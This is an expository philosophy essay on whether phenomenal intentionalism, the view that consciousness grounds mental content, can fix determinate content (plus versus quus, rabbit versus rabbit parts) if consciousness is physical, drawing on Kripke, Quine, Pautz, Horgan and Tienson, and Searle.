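# Whether Physicalist Phenomenal Intentionalism Can Add Any Determinacy Beyond the Physical Facts

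## Phenomenal intentionality, indeterminate content and physicalism

Phenomenal intentionalism is a theory in the philosophy of mind on which intentionality, the aboutness of mental states, comes from consciousness. A thought that snow is white represents snow as being white, and a visual experience can represent a blue cup on a table, whereas a pebble represents nothing. According to phenomenal intentionalists, some mental states represent what they do simply because of what it is like to be in them, and every other state that represents anything does so at least partly because of these conscious states. The label spread through work by Horgan and Tienson (2002) and Brian Loar (2003). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) lists Descartes, Hume, Brentano and Husserl among earlier philosophers who tied thought closely to conscious experience.

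The better-known rivals to phenomenal intentionalism explain what thoughts are about without appealing to consciousness. Some philosophers appeal to tracking relations, which are causal, informational or biological-function relations between an inner state and whatever it responds to. Others appeal to functional role, a state's typical causes and effects among inputs, other states and behaviour. Many phenomenal intentionalists reply that these facts are too coarse to explain how our thoughts can be about quite definite things, and that only conscious experience can explain it. It is much less clear whether someone can argue this way and also believe that consciousness is physical.

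### Content and phenomenal character

Suppose you see a picture hanging crooked on a wall. Your experience represents that there is a picture in front of you and that it hangs crooked. What the experience represents is its content. The experience is accurate if your surroundings match this content, and inaccurate if, for example, the picture is straight and an uneven wall makes it look crooked. There is also something it is like for you to have the experience, which is its phenomenal character. A phenomenal state is any state with a phenomenal character, such as having a toothache or tasting an apple.

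Horgan and Tienson use the example of seeing a crooked picture to argue that the phenomenal character of a perceptual experience is enough to give it a kind of content. They ask the reader to imagine a phenomenal duplicate, a creature whose total experience throughout its existence is exactly like yours. The duplicate might be a brain in a vat, with no picture anywhere near it. Its experience would then be inaccurate, but it would have the same accuracy condition as yours, that there is a crooked picture before the subject. (Which particular picture your experience concerns does depend on where you are.) Horgan and Tienson conclude that you and the duplicate share a kind of content just because you share a phenomenal character. Phenomenal intentionality is representation that a state has simply because of its phenomenal character.

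Suppose you judge that two plus two equals four. The content of this judgement is easy to state, but its phenomenal character is harder to pin down. Perhaps you hear the words in inner speech or picture the numerals, though a German speaker could make the same judgement with different inner speech. Horgan and Tienson hold that there is also something it is like to think that very content. This supposed phenomenal character, which belongs to thinking itself and is distinct from sensations, images and inner speech, is called cognitive phenomenology. Their example is the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which you can hear as a remark about relatives who visit or about going to visit them. They argue that the two experiences as a whole are quite different, even though the sound may be the same.

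The existence of cognitive phenomenology is disputed, and not everyone finds it when they look for it. The arithmetical case depends on it far more than the perceptual one does. It is fairly natural to think that how things look to you already presents the world as being some way. It is much bolder to think that a feeling of thinking could single out one arithmetical function. Philosophers were driven to this idea by a puzzle about determinate content. A state has determinate content when there is a fact that it means one thing and not some rival.

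### Plus, quus and the rabbit

Saul Kripke set out the puzzle in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 plus 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that, given what you have always meant by "plus", you should have said 5. On his story you have been using the word for a different function, quus, which works like this:

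x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5 otherwise

2 quus 2 is 4 and 12 quus 10 is 22, as in addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic admits that his story is wild and no doubt false, but he asks which fact makes it false. He also grants you a perfect memory and faultless arithmetic, so the worry is that you may never have meant anything definite, rather than that you might have forgotten what you meant. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* gives the argument in three lines: no facts about me determine that I mean addition rather than quaddition; if none do, it is not true that I mean addition; so it is not true that I mean addition.

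You were always disposed to answer 125, whether or not anyone had asked, and this rules out a rival with its cut-off at 57. But your dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, and you are not disposed to give any answer about those. Kripke therefore defines a function that agrees with addition whenever the numbers are small enough for you to have any disposition to add them, and that gives 5 for all the rest. Everything you have done, and everything you would do if asked, fits this function as well as it fits addition. From here on, "quus" can stand for any such rival, wherever its cut-off is. I use 57 only to keep the example small.

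Kripke argues that we can't settle whether you mean addition by asking what answers you would give with a bigger brain and a longer life. He says nobody knows what a person with a brain stuffed full of extra matter would do. They might go mad, or start behaving according to a quus-like rule. If we stipulate that you would carry out your present intentions about large numbers, we assume what the sceptic asked us to explain, namely what makes those intentions about addition. Appealing to a simpler procedure raises the same problem. If you say that by adding you mean putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result, the sceptic can ask what makes it the case that by "count" you meant count, and not some function that matches counting only for heaps of a manageable size.

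Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, restates the problem for thought rather than words. You believe that two plus two equals four, but you don't believe any of the infinitely many similar contents, such as that two quus-one two equals four or that two quus-two two equals four, where each quus function departs from addition only for numbers too large for us to compute. If facts about your behaviour and functional organisation make this so, Pautz wants an explanation of how they select the addition content. He adds that the same problem arises if you think in an inner code, because your dispositions to use its symbols are limited too.

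W. V. Quine had found a similar gap in 1960, in ordinary talk about objects. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, meaning parts still joined to the animal. A linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit goes by can translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". Pointing will not decide between them, because anyone who points at the rabbit also points at its parts. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one doesn't settle it either, because the linguist must first translate the word for "same", and he can take it to mean "part of the same rabbit as". Quine held that such schemes of interpretation hardly differ over which sentences are true, and concluded that no fact decides how the words divide up the world (Williams 2008, *Gavagai again*). The details of the rabbit case have met more resistance than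 those of the quus case. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor both proposed counterexamples, and other philosophers have tried to repair the argument.

Neither puzzle proves that the physical facts leave content open. Pautz points out that physicalists have offered many answers to Quine and Kripke, and objects that the phenomenal intentionalists he is criticising neither refute these answers one by one nor give a reason in principle why all of them must fail. He does agree that the answers built on tracking relations have been a "dismal failure". The puzzles do show that one natural candidate for the physical fact that fixes content, the sum of a person's dispositions to answer, fits more than one assignment of content. Anyone who thinks that some other physical fact does better needs to say which fact it is or give a reason for thinking that there is one although we cannot identify it.

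### Weak, moderate and strong forms

Phenomenal intentionalists do not all make the same claim about how much of the mind's representation comes from phenomenal character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three theses, here in slightly plainer words:

- Weak: some states that represent have phenomenal intentionality.
- Moderate: every state that represents either has phenomenal intentionality or gets its content at least partly from states that have it.
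- Strong: every state that represents has phenomenal intentionality, and there is no other kind of representation.

All three concern actual mental states. They allow that some merely possible creature might represent things in a way that has nothing to do with consciousness.

The weak thesis is popular, and philosophers who otherwise disagree can accept it. It even follows from the view that phenomenal states are a kind of representational state, which many people hold because they hope to explain consciousness in terms of representation, not the reverse. The strong thesis has few defenders, among them David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici. It has trouble with standing beliefs. You believed that grass is green while asleep last night, but it is hard to find a phenomenal state that could be that belief.

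The moderate thesis allows that a sleeping person has beliefs. John Searle treats such a belief as a disposition to have conscious thoughts with the same or related content. For Loar, and for Horgan and Tienson, unconscious states get their content from their functional relations to phenomenal ones. Uriah Kriegel takes their content to be whatever an ideally rational interpreter would assign to them. "Phenomenal intentionalism" without a qualifier usually means the moderate thesis, because it is the strongest one that most people in the tradition accept. Defenders of the strong thesis are phenomenal intentionalists too.

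A second disagreement is about how a phenomenal state is connected to its content. Some hold that the phenomenal state grounds the content. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. On many views of language, for example, the word "dog" means dog in virtue of what speakers intend to communicate with it, and not the reverse. If phenomenal character grounds content in this way, then having the character and having the content are distinct, and the character is more basic.

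Others, including Mendelovici and the later Pitt, hold that the phenomenal state and the representing state are identical. On this view there is one state with two descriptions, just as "water" and "H2O" name one liquid, so it makes no sense to ask how the phenomenal state gives rise to the representing state. Horgan and Tienson can be read either way. They write that phenomenology "constitutively" determines content, meaning that a state has its content by virtue of its phenomenology and not merely as a matter of natural law. They insist that any two possible phenomenal duplicates share the relevant content. Defenders of grounding and defenders of identity can accept this, so most of the trouble with physicalism arises for both.

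### Physicalism, necessitation and supervenience

In slogan form, physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical. More exactly, it is the view that every fact either is physical or is one that the physical facts fix with metaphysical necessity. Physicalists accept that there are marriages, moods and elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) presents their idea as being that such things do not seem physical at first glance but still meet the condition of being physical. For example, where every car is, how fast each one moves and where the drivers are trying to go together settle whether there is a traffic jam, so the jam is not a further ingredient. A physicalist thinks that a toothache, or a thought about tomorrow, relates to physical facts in broadly this way. Functional facts count as physical here, so a physicalist may appeal to what a brain state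 does as well as to what it is made of.

One fact metaphysically necessitates another when the first could not possibly hold without the second. For example, if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, Ann must be taller than Carl. Laws of nature connect facts more weakly. Heat makes an iron bar expand, but there seems to be no contradiction in a universe with other laws where a heated bar stays the same size. Dualists hold that physical facts are connected to conscious experience at most in this weaker way, and so that phenomenal facts are further facts about the world, beyond the physical ones.

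One kind of fact supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The standard illustration is David Lewis's dot-matrix picture, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physicalism borrows. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or no dot at each point. Two pictures could not differ in symmetry without differing in their dots, although two very different arrangements of dots may both be symmetrical. Physicalists hold that phenomenal character and content supervene on the physical facts in the same way, so two people who were alike in every physical respect, including their histories and surroundings, could not differ in what their experience is like or in what they are thinking.

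Grounding is finer than either of these relations. Your having had toast for breakfast necessitates that two plus two equals four, because two plus two could not fail to equal four, but it does not ground that fact. Necessitation can also run both ways, as between a polygon's having three sides and its having three angles, whereas grounding runs only one way. A physicalist who claims that the physical facts necessitate your meaning plus has therefore not yet explained why you mean plus. Pautz demands an explanation, which requires more than necessitation. A physicalist might reject this demand and hold that the necessary connection exists even though no one can give the explanation.

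### What consciousness is supposed to add

Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition by "plus" is an experience with its own feel. He rejected it because he took such a feel to be like a headache or a tickle, which doesn't determine what you should answer when someone asks for 68 plus 57. Phenomenal intentionalists think he had the wrong kind of experience in mind. A visual experience of a crooked picture presents a crooked picture from the start, without your having to attach a meaning to a bare sensation afterwards. They think the experience of judging that two plus two equals four presents its content just as directly.

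Horgan and Tienson apply this to Quine's example. They call it "plainly false" that there is any indeterminacy about whether you are thinking that rabbits have tails or that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets, because what it is like to have the one thought differs from what it would be like to have the other. Graham, Horgan and Tienson (2007) generalize the point in *Consciousness and intentionality*. They accept that the physical facts, perhaps even together with the facts about a thinker's links to the environment, do not settle what a mental state is about. But they hold that "content determinacy is fixed phenomenally", a line Pautz uses as the epigraph of his reply.

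Pautz states this precisely as the thesis that, for at least some kinds of cognitive phenomenology, there is a unique content such that, necessarily, anyone who has that phenomenology has an occurrent belief or desire with that content. An occurrent belief is one that is going through your mind now. He thinks the thesis is badly underdeveloped, and its defenders have indeed said little about how a phenomenal character picks out one function from among infinitely many. Galen Strawson asks how cognitive experience could ever deliver determinateness and replies, "It just can."

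Phenomenal intentionalism leaves open what phenomenal states are, and Pautz complains that its defenders have said very little about this. The theory itself doesn't rule out that phenomenal character is physical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it could even consist in functional role or tracking. Graham and colleagues claim that phenomenology settles content and physical facts do not, and they allow that this combination might amount to dualism. A physicalist who likes the theory will want to avoid dualism and still hold that consciousness makes thought determinate. Suppose the physical facts, including the functional facts, leave open whether someone means plus or quus. Can her phenomenal states settle the matter if they are themselves physical, or if the physical facts necessitate them? And if the physical facts do not leave it open, is there any determinacy left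 for consciousness to add?

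## The argument that physicalism leaves phenomenal facts nothing to settle

Suppose Ann judges that two plus two equals four, and nothing about her brain, behaviour or surroundings settles whether she is thinking of plus or quus. A phenomenal intentionalist may say that what the judgement is like for Ann settles it. A physicalist can't say this, because on her view Ann's brain, behaviour and surroundings already fix what the judgement is like. If they fix the experience, and the experience fixes the content, then they fix the content too, contrary to the supposition. This reasoning doesn't depend on anything peculiar to consciousness, and would apply equally to anything else they fix, such as moods or traffic jams.

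### Four claims that cannot all be true

Each of these claims has its defenders:

- Determinacy: there is a fact that Ann is thinking of plus and not quus.
- Phenomenal fixing: if there is such a fact, what Ann's experience is like necessitates it.
- Physicalism about experience: the physical facts necessitate what Ann's experience is like.
- Openness: the physical facts do not necessitate that Ann is thinking of plus and not quus.

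Let P be all the physical facts, Q the facts about what Ann's experience is like, and C the fact that she is thinking of plus and not quus. The four claims then lead to a contradiction:

1. Determinacy and Phenomenal fixing together imply that Q necessitates C.
2. According to Physicalism about experience, P necessitates Q.
3. Take any possible situation in which P holds. Q holds there too, by line 2, and so C holds there, by line 1.
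4. So P necessitates C, which is what Openness denies.

Line 3 relies on the transitivity of necessitation. Being a square necessitates having four sides, which necessitates having more than three, so being a square necessitates having more than three. This pattern of reasoning is very hard to deny. The proof doesn't use grounding, whose transitivity some philosophers dispute.

The contradiction depends on all four claims. If there is no fact about whether Ann means plus or quus, for example, then her experience has nothing to fix, and the other three claims can be true together.

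Some phenomenal intentionalists think that experience only partly determines what a thought is about. Strawson writes, in a passage that Pautz quotes, that cognitive experience can make a thought determinate "in causal context". A thought about a particular river presumably depends on which river the thinker has come across. (Strawson adds that a thought about the number 2 needs no such context.) This doesn't remove the contradiction, because Ann's causal context is physical and so already part of P. P also necessitates her experience, so if her experience and causal context together necessitate C, then P necessitates C.

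The argument works only if "necessitates" means the same thing throughout. If only laws of nature connect P with Q, then P and those laws together necessitate C, but P alone does not. A dualist can accept this and still believe Openness. She can agree that, given the actual laws, anyone physically just like Ann will mean plus, but add that the laws could have been different, and that a physical duplicate of Ann might then have meant quus or nothing.

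Someone could also try to avoid the contradiction by reading Openness as a claim about what we can find out, but as stated above it concerns what the physical facts necessitate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Martian who knows every physical fact on Earth but can't tell whether we represent rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. The Martian's ignorance is at best indirect evidence for Openness, because the physical facts might necessitate that we represent rabbits even if nobody could work this out from them. Some physicalists already believe that the physical facts necessitate consciousness itself in this way.

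### What each position gives up

Quine and Kripke's sceptic both give up Determinacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, Quine thought that talk of meaning had no place in the objective account of the world that science aims at, though he did not think it was senseless. One could also give up Determinacy for only some thoughts. Pautz mentions the view that simple perceptual beliefs have determinate contents because they are so close to sensory experience, while beliefs about electrons or arithmetic are radically indeterminate. Horgan and Graham would reply that the determinacy of our thoughts is just obvious. Pautz doubts that introspection can make anyone certain about such a theoretical question, which Quine and many others have answered differently.

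Philosophers who explain content by tracking or functional role, such as Fodor, Dretske and Lewis, give up Openness and don't need Phenomenal fixing. Others follow Brentano and hold that aboutness can't be explained in other terms. They give up Phenomenal fixing because they think that C is a further fact which neither P nor Q fixes. This lets them keep Openness, Determinacy and even Physicalism about experience.

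Graham, Horgan and Tienson accept Determinacy, Phenomenal fixing and Openness, so they have to give up Physicalism about experience. They were too cautious in saying only that their view might amount to dualism, at least if they meant Openness to cover all the physical facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, phenomenal intentionalism alone does not entail dualism about consciousness, but it does when combined with the claims that content is determinate and that the physical facts, taken together, do not fix it.

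A physicalist who wants to keep both Determinacy and Phenomenal fixing must therefore give up Openness. She can still say that Ann's experience fixes what Ann is thinking about, as long as she adds that the physical facts fix it too.

The main reason for thinking that consciousness fixes the content of thoughts about addition depends on Openness. Pautz sets out the reasoning of Graham and his colleagues roughly as follows. There are determinate facts about what we believe and mean. The physical facts could not fix them. If the physical facts don't fix them, only cognitive phenomenology could. So cognitive phenomenology fixes them. The second step is Openness, so a physicalist who has rejected it can't use this argument and needs some other reason to believe that Ann's experience fixes what Ann is thinking about.

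She may have other reasons for believing that experience has content of its own. One is Horgan and Tienson's argument from phenomenal duplicates. Another is an argument of Charles Siewert's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs. If it looks to you as if there is something X-shaped in front of you, you are accurate if there is and inaccurate if there isn't, and Siewert thinks that how things seem to you is enough to make this so. Neither argument requires the physical facts to leave anything open. But both are most convincing for perception, and much more would be needed to show that an experience can distinguish plus from quus.

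### Reinterpreting a simple creature

A shorter argument seems to show something stronger, that if phenomenal facts are physical, they cannot make the content of thoughts determinate. Suppose someone reinterprets all of Ann's thoughts about plus as thoughts about quus and leaves every non-semantic fact about her unchanged.

1. The quus interpretation respects all the physical facts.
2. Phenomenal facts are among the physical facts.
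3. So the quus interpretation respects the phenomenal facts.

If this is right, the quus interpretation is consistent with all of Ann's conscious life, however rich, so nothing in that life can show that the interpretation is wrong.

It is easier to see what "respects" means here with a creature much simpler than Ann. Imagine a pond animal with two inner states, A and B. Here is everything physical that matters about them, with two rival assignments of content underneath:

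| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | bright water | dark water |
| Usual effect | the animal dives | the animal rises |
| Natural assignment | the water is bright | the water is dark |
| Swapped assignment | the water is dark | the water is bright |

The swapped assignment is consistent with the first two rows. Someone who accepts it agrees that bright water causes A and that A makes the animal dive, but thinks that A represents darkness and that the animal is therefore wrong about the water nearly all the time.

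This is a silly interpretation, but the facts about causes rule it out only given a principle that connects causes with contents, for example that a state represents whatever usually causes it, or that animals are mostly right about their surroundings. Neither principle is in the table. Without such a principle, you could add any number of facts about cells, movements or the animal's ancestors without contradicting the swapped assignment, because the two assignments differ only about content and none of these facts is about content.

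Suppose that the animal is conscious, and that we add a row for what its states are like. State A has feel f and state B has feel g. If we say nothing more about the feels, the swapped assignment still contradicts nothing. This is true whether f is a pattern of firing cells or something nonphysical, so a dualist who adds f and g as further facts, but describes them only as feels, can't exclude the swapped assignment any more than the physicalist can. Kripke's objection to treating meaning "plus" as a headache-like feel applies to both.

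If the new row instead states that in A it seems to the animal that the water is bright, it does exclude the swapped assignment, because this fact already concerns what the animal represents. Phenomenal intentionalists think that experience inherently has content in this way. If they are right, then what it is like for Ann to judge that two plus two equals four is already a matter of thinking about plus, and anyone who interprets her as thinking about quus gets a phenomenal fact wrong.

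A physicalist who accepts this should reject line 1 of the short argument. She thinks the phenomenal fact is a physical fact, or at least that the physical facts necessitate it. Since the quus interpretation is incompatible with the phenomenal fact, it is also incompatible with the physical facts. In the case of the pond animal, she should say either that the table left out a physical fact or that the facts in it necessitate a further fact that isn't listed there.

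The short argument doesn't show that phenomenal facts can't help settle content if they are physical, because it reaches that conclusion only by assuming in line 1 that the physical facts leave content open. The proof from the four claims is more careful. It shows only that the claims can't all be true, and it applies whether or not phenomenal character has content built in.

No physical description of Ann will ever contain the word "plus" used for what she means, but this doesn't establish line 1, because it doesn't show that the quus interpretation could be true. Imagine a complete list of the molecules in a glass, most of which are H2O. The sentence "There is no water in the glass" doesn't contradict anything on the list word for word, but it can't be true if the list is. An interpretation can likewise contradict none of the listed physical facts word for word and still be impossible given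 those facts. Openness requires that the quus interpretation be possible given the physical facts, and the table for the pond animal shows only that the swapped assignment is free of contradiction.

Kripke's and Quine's puzzles are better evidence for Openness than the swapped assignment is, because they also test the connecting principles. The principle that a state represents whatever usually causes it rules out the swap, but the principle that you mean the function your dispositions fit doesn't rule out quus, because your dispositions fit quus as well as they fit plus. The more principles fail in this way, the more reason we have to suspect that no such principle is true. This isn't a proof, since the right principle might be one that nobody has thought of.

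### Which physical facts?

Whether Openness should worry a physicalist depends on which facts count as "the physical facts". Philosophers often say that the physical facts leave content open after considering only some of those facts, usually the ones about behaviour. A physicalist can agree that a limited set of physical facts leaves content open, as long as the physical facts that fix experience include some outside that set.

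| Facts that leave content open | What a physicalist can still say fixes experience, and content with it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and dispositions to behave | inner causes and effects, the make-up of the brain, or links to the world |
| Functional organisation: how inputs, inner states and behaviour cause one another | the make-up of the brain, or history and surroundings |
| Intrinsic states of the brain | links to the world, past or present |
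| Links to the world: causes, history, biological function | intrinsic states of the brain, or its inner organisation |
| All physical facts together | nothing |

Suppose Ann and Bea are disposed to give the same answers to every sum either could attempt, but their brains work differently. A physicalist might say that Ann's brain state constitutes an experience of thinking about plus, and Bea's an experience of thinking about quus. Consciousness would then settle something that behaviour leaves open, without requiring anything non-physical. This view is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that two people can mean different things by "plus" even though no conversation between them could ever reveal the difference. Some people will think this is reason enough to reject it.

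A physicalist might hope to make the more general claim that only the unconscious physical facts leave content open. Searle argues for something like this about the different ways a mind can represent the same thing, such as thinking of a man as Superman or as Clark Kent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of his argument, no unconscious physical or functional facts can determine which way the mind is representing the thing, and only consciousness can. If conscious states are physical states, this is compatible with the physical facts as a whole determining how the mind represents the thing.

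A physicalist can't always separate the unconscious physical facts from the conscious ones. No particle in Ann's brain is conscious, so the facts about where each particle is and what it is doing seem to be unconscious facts. But most physicalists think that those facts, perhaps with similar facts about her surroundings, necessitate everything about her experience. If they do, and her experience necessitates that she means plus, then those facts necessitate it too. The physicalist can separate the two kinds of fact only by describing Ann more coarsely, for example by saying what Ann does but not how her brain does it.

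When Quine said that there is no fact of the matter about which of two rival translation manuals is right, he had all the physical facts in mind. He explained this in "Things and Their Place in Theories", in *Theories and Things* (1981). In the slightly simplified version that A. W. Moore gives in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, two accounts are physically equivalent when they are compatible with all the same distributions of fundamental physical states. Quine thinks that the rival manuals are physically equivalent in this sense.

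Moore distinguishes indeterminacy of translation from a lack of evidence. Two theories of the geometry of space might fit every possible observation even though only one of them is true, in which case there is a fact of the matter that we can't discover. On Quine's view, two rival translation manuals fit all the facts as well as all possible observations. Moore also points out that Quine isn't denying ordinary truths about what words denote. It can be a fact that "rabbit" denotes rabbits, and this would not have been a fact if people had used the word differently. But the facts don't settle the choice between this account and its equivalent rivals.

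Quine's definition of physical equivalence is stricter than the problem about Ann requires, because it covers every possible distribution of physical states, including those in which people talk quite differently. Two manuals might both fit everything about the actual speakers of a language, even though only one would have fitted if those speakers had used their word for "same" differently. The manuals would not be physically equivalent in Quine's sense, but the actual physical facts would still not rule out either one. For Ann, we need only ask whether plus and quus both fit the actual physical facts.

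Quine also has an unusually broad idea of what counts as physical. According to Moore, Quine takes physics to be the science that identifies whichever fundamental states make up everything that happens. If Cartesian souls did things, physics would have to include their states, so a dualist's phenomenal facts might well count as physical. On this usage, someone who believes that consciousness settles what Ann means can't accept Quine's claim about the physical facts and simply add consciousness, because he meant the claim to cover everything that happens. That person has to say that Quine was wrong and that the two interpretations of Ann are not physically equivalent. If we use "physical" more narrowly, to exclude a dualist's phenomenal facts, the dualist can agree with Quine about the physical facts and say that there are others.

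In any case, Quine probably gave phenomenal intentionalists no reason to believe Openness. Searle (2010), in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, begins his assessment of Quine's thesis with Quine's original behaviourist assumptions. The linguist in the "gavagai" story has only the speakers' behaviour, and what prompts it, as evidence. To conclude from this that all the physical facts leave translation open, we need to assume that other physical facts, such as facts about brains, matter to meaning only through their effects on behaviour. Phenomenal intentionalists can't easily assume this, because they think that what someone means depends on her experience, and many of them think that two people could behave alike and have different experiences.

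Moore has useful questions for anyone who is sure that no physical facts could settle what a word denotes. If facts about behaviour don't settle it, could facts about the nervous system, or about the causal relations between uses of the word and the things it denotes? If those don't either, could physical facts of some unfamiliar kind? What Graham and his colleagues say about a thinker's links to her environment doesn't yet address the nervous system, or kinds of physical fact that nobody has considered.

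Kripke's puzzle relies less on behaviourism, because it rests on the fact that our dispositions are finite. Ann's brain is finite too, but so is her experience of judging that two plus two equals four. It lasts a second or two, and she doesn't run through every possible sum in that time. Anyone who thinks that this experience can be about plus already accepts that something finite can be about a function with infinitely many values. They therefore need a reason other than the brain's finitude to deny that a fact about Ann's brain could make it the case that she means plus.

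### Explaining a fact without adding one

A physicalist who rejects Openness may still say that Ann's experience explains why Ann is thinking of plus and not quus, even though the physical facts fix both the experience and the content. But the physicalist can't say that the experience settles anything the physical facts together leave open.

There is nothing strange about this kind of explanation in general. Suppose a traffic jam makes you late for work. The facts about the cars fix the jam and, together with a few other facts, your lateness too. But the jam is still a good explanation of your lateness, and in one way it is better than a list of the cars' positions and speeds, because much of that list is irrelevant. If the red van and the blue lorry had swapped places, there would still have been a jam and you would still have been late.

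Ann's experience might be like the jam. Perhaps many different brains, including some made of different materials, could have the experience of thinking that two plus two equals four. If having that experience is enough for thinking of plus, then all these thinkers have the experience in common, and it explains why each of them means plus despite the differences between their brains. A physicalist who thinks the experience is one particular type of brain state can't give this explanation, because for her the phenomenal explanation is the neural explanation in different words.

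We understand how a traffic jam makes people late. Cars can't drive through one another, so if the cars in front of you don't move, neither do you. We have no similar explanation of how Ann's experience makes her think of plus. If her experience is a bare feel, we need a principle that connects the feel with plus and not with quus, and nobody has one. If her experience has its content built in, we don't need such a principle, but the experience explains very little. "Ann is thinking of plus because she is having an experience of thinking of plus" may be true, but it won't help anyone who wondered how she could be thinking of plus. They will still want to know why the physical facts give her that experience and not an experience of thinking of quus.

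Pautz presses a related point against theories on which phenomenal states are functional states. Someone who identifies the two believes in no "more facts" than Fodor and Lewis do, so she has only the same materials for answering Kripke. That is true, but the hard part may be choosing among those materials. Even if the physical facts fix content, there are a great many of them, and philosophers disagree about which ones matter. Fodor thinks a certain pattern of causal dependence on the environment matters, while Lewis thinks a state's typical role in a population does. A physicalist who accepts Phenomenal fixing can answer that the facts that matter are whichever ones make up Ann's conscious thinking. This is a substantive claim that could count against some theories. If Ann's experience doesn't depend on her evolutionary history, for example, then neither does the part of her content that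 the experience fixes.

To use this answer we would need to find out which physical facts make up a given experience. For pain or colour, we can compare people's brains with what they tell us about their experiences, but this doesn't help us distinguish thinking of plus from thinking of quus. Ann says she is thinking of plus, but someone thinking of quus would say the same thing, because they would use "plus" to mean quus.

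We can also test whether experience explains anything by imagining it removed while everything else stays the same. Pautz describes a community whose members are like us in every physical respect and in all their sensory experience, but who have no cognitive phenomenology. He says Graham and his colleagues would have to show that these people's thoughts are much less determinate than ours. They have not shown this, but if they are dualists they can at least regard the community as possible. A physicalist can't, because she thinks anyone physically just like us has all of our phenomenology. She can only compare Ann with someone who differs from her both physically and in experience. If that person's thoughts are less determinate than Ann's, a physicalist like Lewis can say that the physical difference explains this, without mentioning consciousness.

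## If phenomenal states are brain states

A physicalist who keeps Phenomenal fixing must say what Ann's experience is, and the most direct answer is that it is a state of her brain. Let P be the phenomenal character of Ann's judging that two plus two equals four, apart from any accompanying inner speech or imagery. Let M be a property her brain has at that moment, some pattern of neural activity. On the neural identity theory, P and M are one property, much as lightning is a certain kind of electrical discharge. Philosophers first proposed theories like this for pains and colour sensations, and Pautz asks what happens if we extend them to thought. If P is M, and having P necessitates thinking that two plus two equals four, then merely having M necessitates thinking it. Another neural property would necessitate thinking that there is a picture on the wall behind you, and so on for every thought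 whose content is fixed by experience.

M is an intrinsic property, meaning that Ann has it because of how she is in herself at the time, regardless of her surroundings or history. Her height is intrinsic in this sense, but being somebody's aunt is not. M normally has certain causes in the world and certain effects on what Ann says, but it could have occurred with very different causes and effects.

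Identifying phenomenal states with brain states suits phenomenal intentionalists who think that experience depends only on what is inside the subject. They often appeal to a brain in a vat. Pautz describes an extreme version, a brain that formed by accident and has always been isolated, so its states never acquired the function of tracking anything. If such a brain can have exactly your experience, then you and the brain must share any physical property that constitutes that experience. You don't share surroundings, a body or a past, but you could share a neural state. Pautz thinks the neural identity theory might be the only naturalistic theory that fits this kind of internalism.

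Phenomenal intentionalists usually claim only that experience fixes narrow content, the content that two people with matching brains always share. So the theory doesn't have to explain thoughts about particular rivers, which depend on more than the thinker's brain. But arithmetical thoughts are among the best candidates for having narrow content, so if the theory is true, Ann's brain should be enough to determine that she is thinking of plus.

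### What Quine left out

Quine's argument leaves room for this theory because he deliberately ignored what goes on in speakers' heads. Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, finds two reasons for this in Quine's *Word and Object*. The linguist can't observe the processes that lead from a stimulus to an utterance, and those processes differ between speakers who still communicate smoothly. Quine compares people who grow up with the same language to bushes trained into the shape of identical elephants. The twigs inside each bush run differently, but the elephants look the same from outside.

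Neither reason shows that the twigs are irrelevant to what someone means. Take Ann and Bea again, whose answers to sums always agree. Suppose Ann's brain adds column by column, carrying where needed. Bea's does the same, but first a small group of cells checks whether the numbers exceed some enormous limit, and would make her answer 5 if they ever did. It's natural to think this difference bears on which of them means plus, though Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes Bea's extra cells part of how she adds and not a fault. The difference helps physicalists in general more than it helps phenomenal intentionalists, because it concerns how inner states cause one another, and someone with no interest in consciousness could appeal to it just as well.

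Searle does appeal to consciousness. His paper, which first appeared in 1987, uses Quine's conclusion as an argument against Quine's behaviourist premises. *Objections to Quine* (2017), a course handout, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. If meaning consists in a pattern of stimuli and responses, the neural mechanism between them is inessential, so there is no fact about whether "rabbit" means rabbit or undetached rabbit part, even when you use the word yourself. But you know that you mean rabbit, so meaning doesn't consist only in a pattern of stimuli and responses. Searle adds that if Quine's conclusion were right, "we would not even be able to understand its formulation", since we would hear no real difference between the English phrases he uses to state it.

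Gregory thinks a behaviourist can explain all this. We understand Quine's thesis because we can see that translating a word as "rabbit" or as "rabbit stage" would force different choices elsewhere, for example about plurals and "same". When Searle looks inward, he finds his disposition to take English at face value. If a friend asks you to spear a couple of rabbits for a feast, you don't stop to ask whether rabbit parts would do. Reinterpreting your own language would be tedious, so you don't do it, and this can feel like knowing a determinate meaning.

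This explains how Searle could have his conviction even if it were false, but it doesn't show that it is false. Searle's appeal to the difference between the two English phrases has another weakness. Gregory imagines a language with two words, "gavagai" and "gavagug". One scheme translates them as "rabbit" and "rabbit stage", and another as "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit". The words differ in meaning on either scheme. So even if you are right that "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" differ in meaning for you, that alone doesn't settle which means which.

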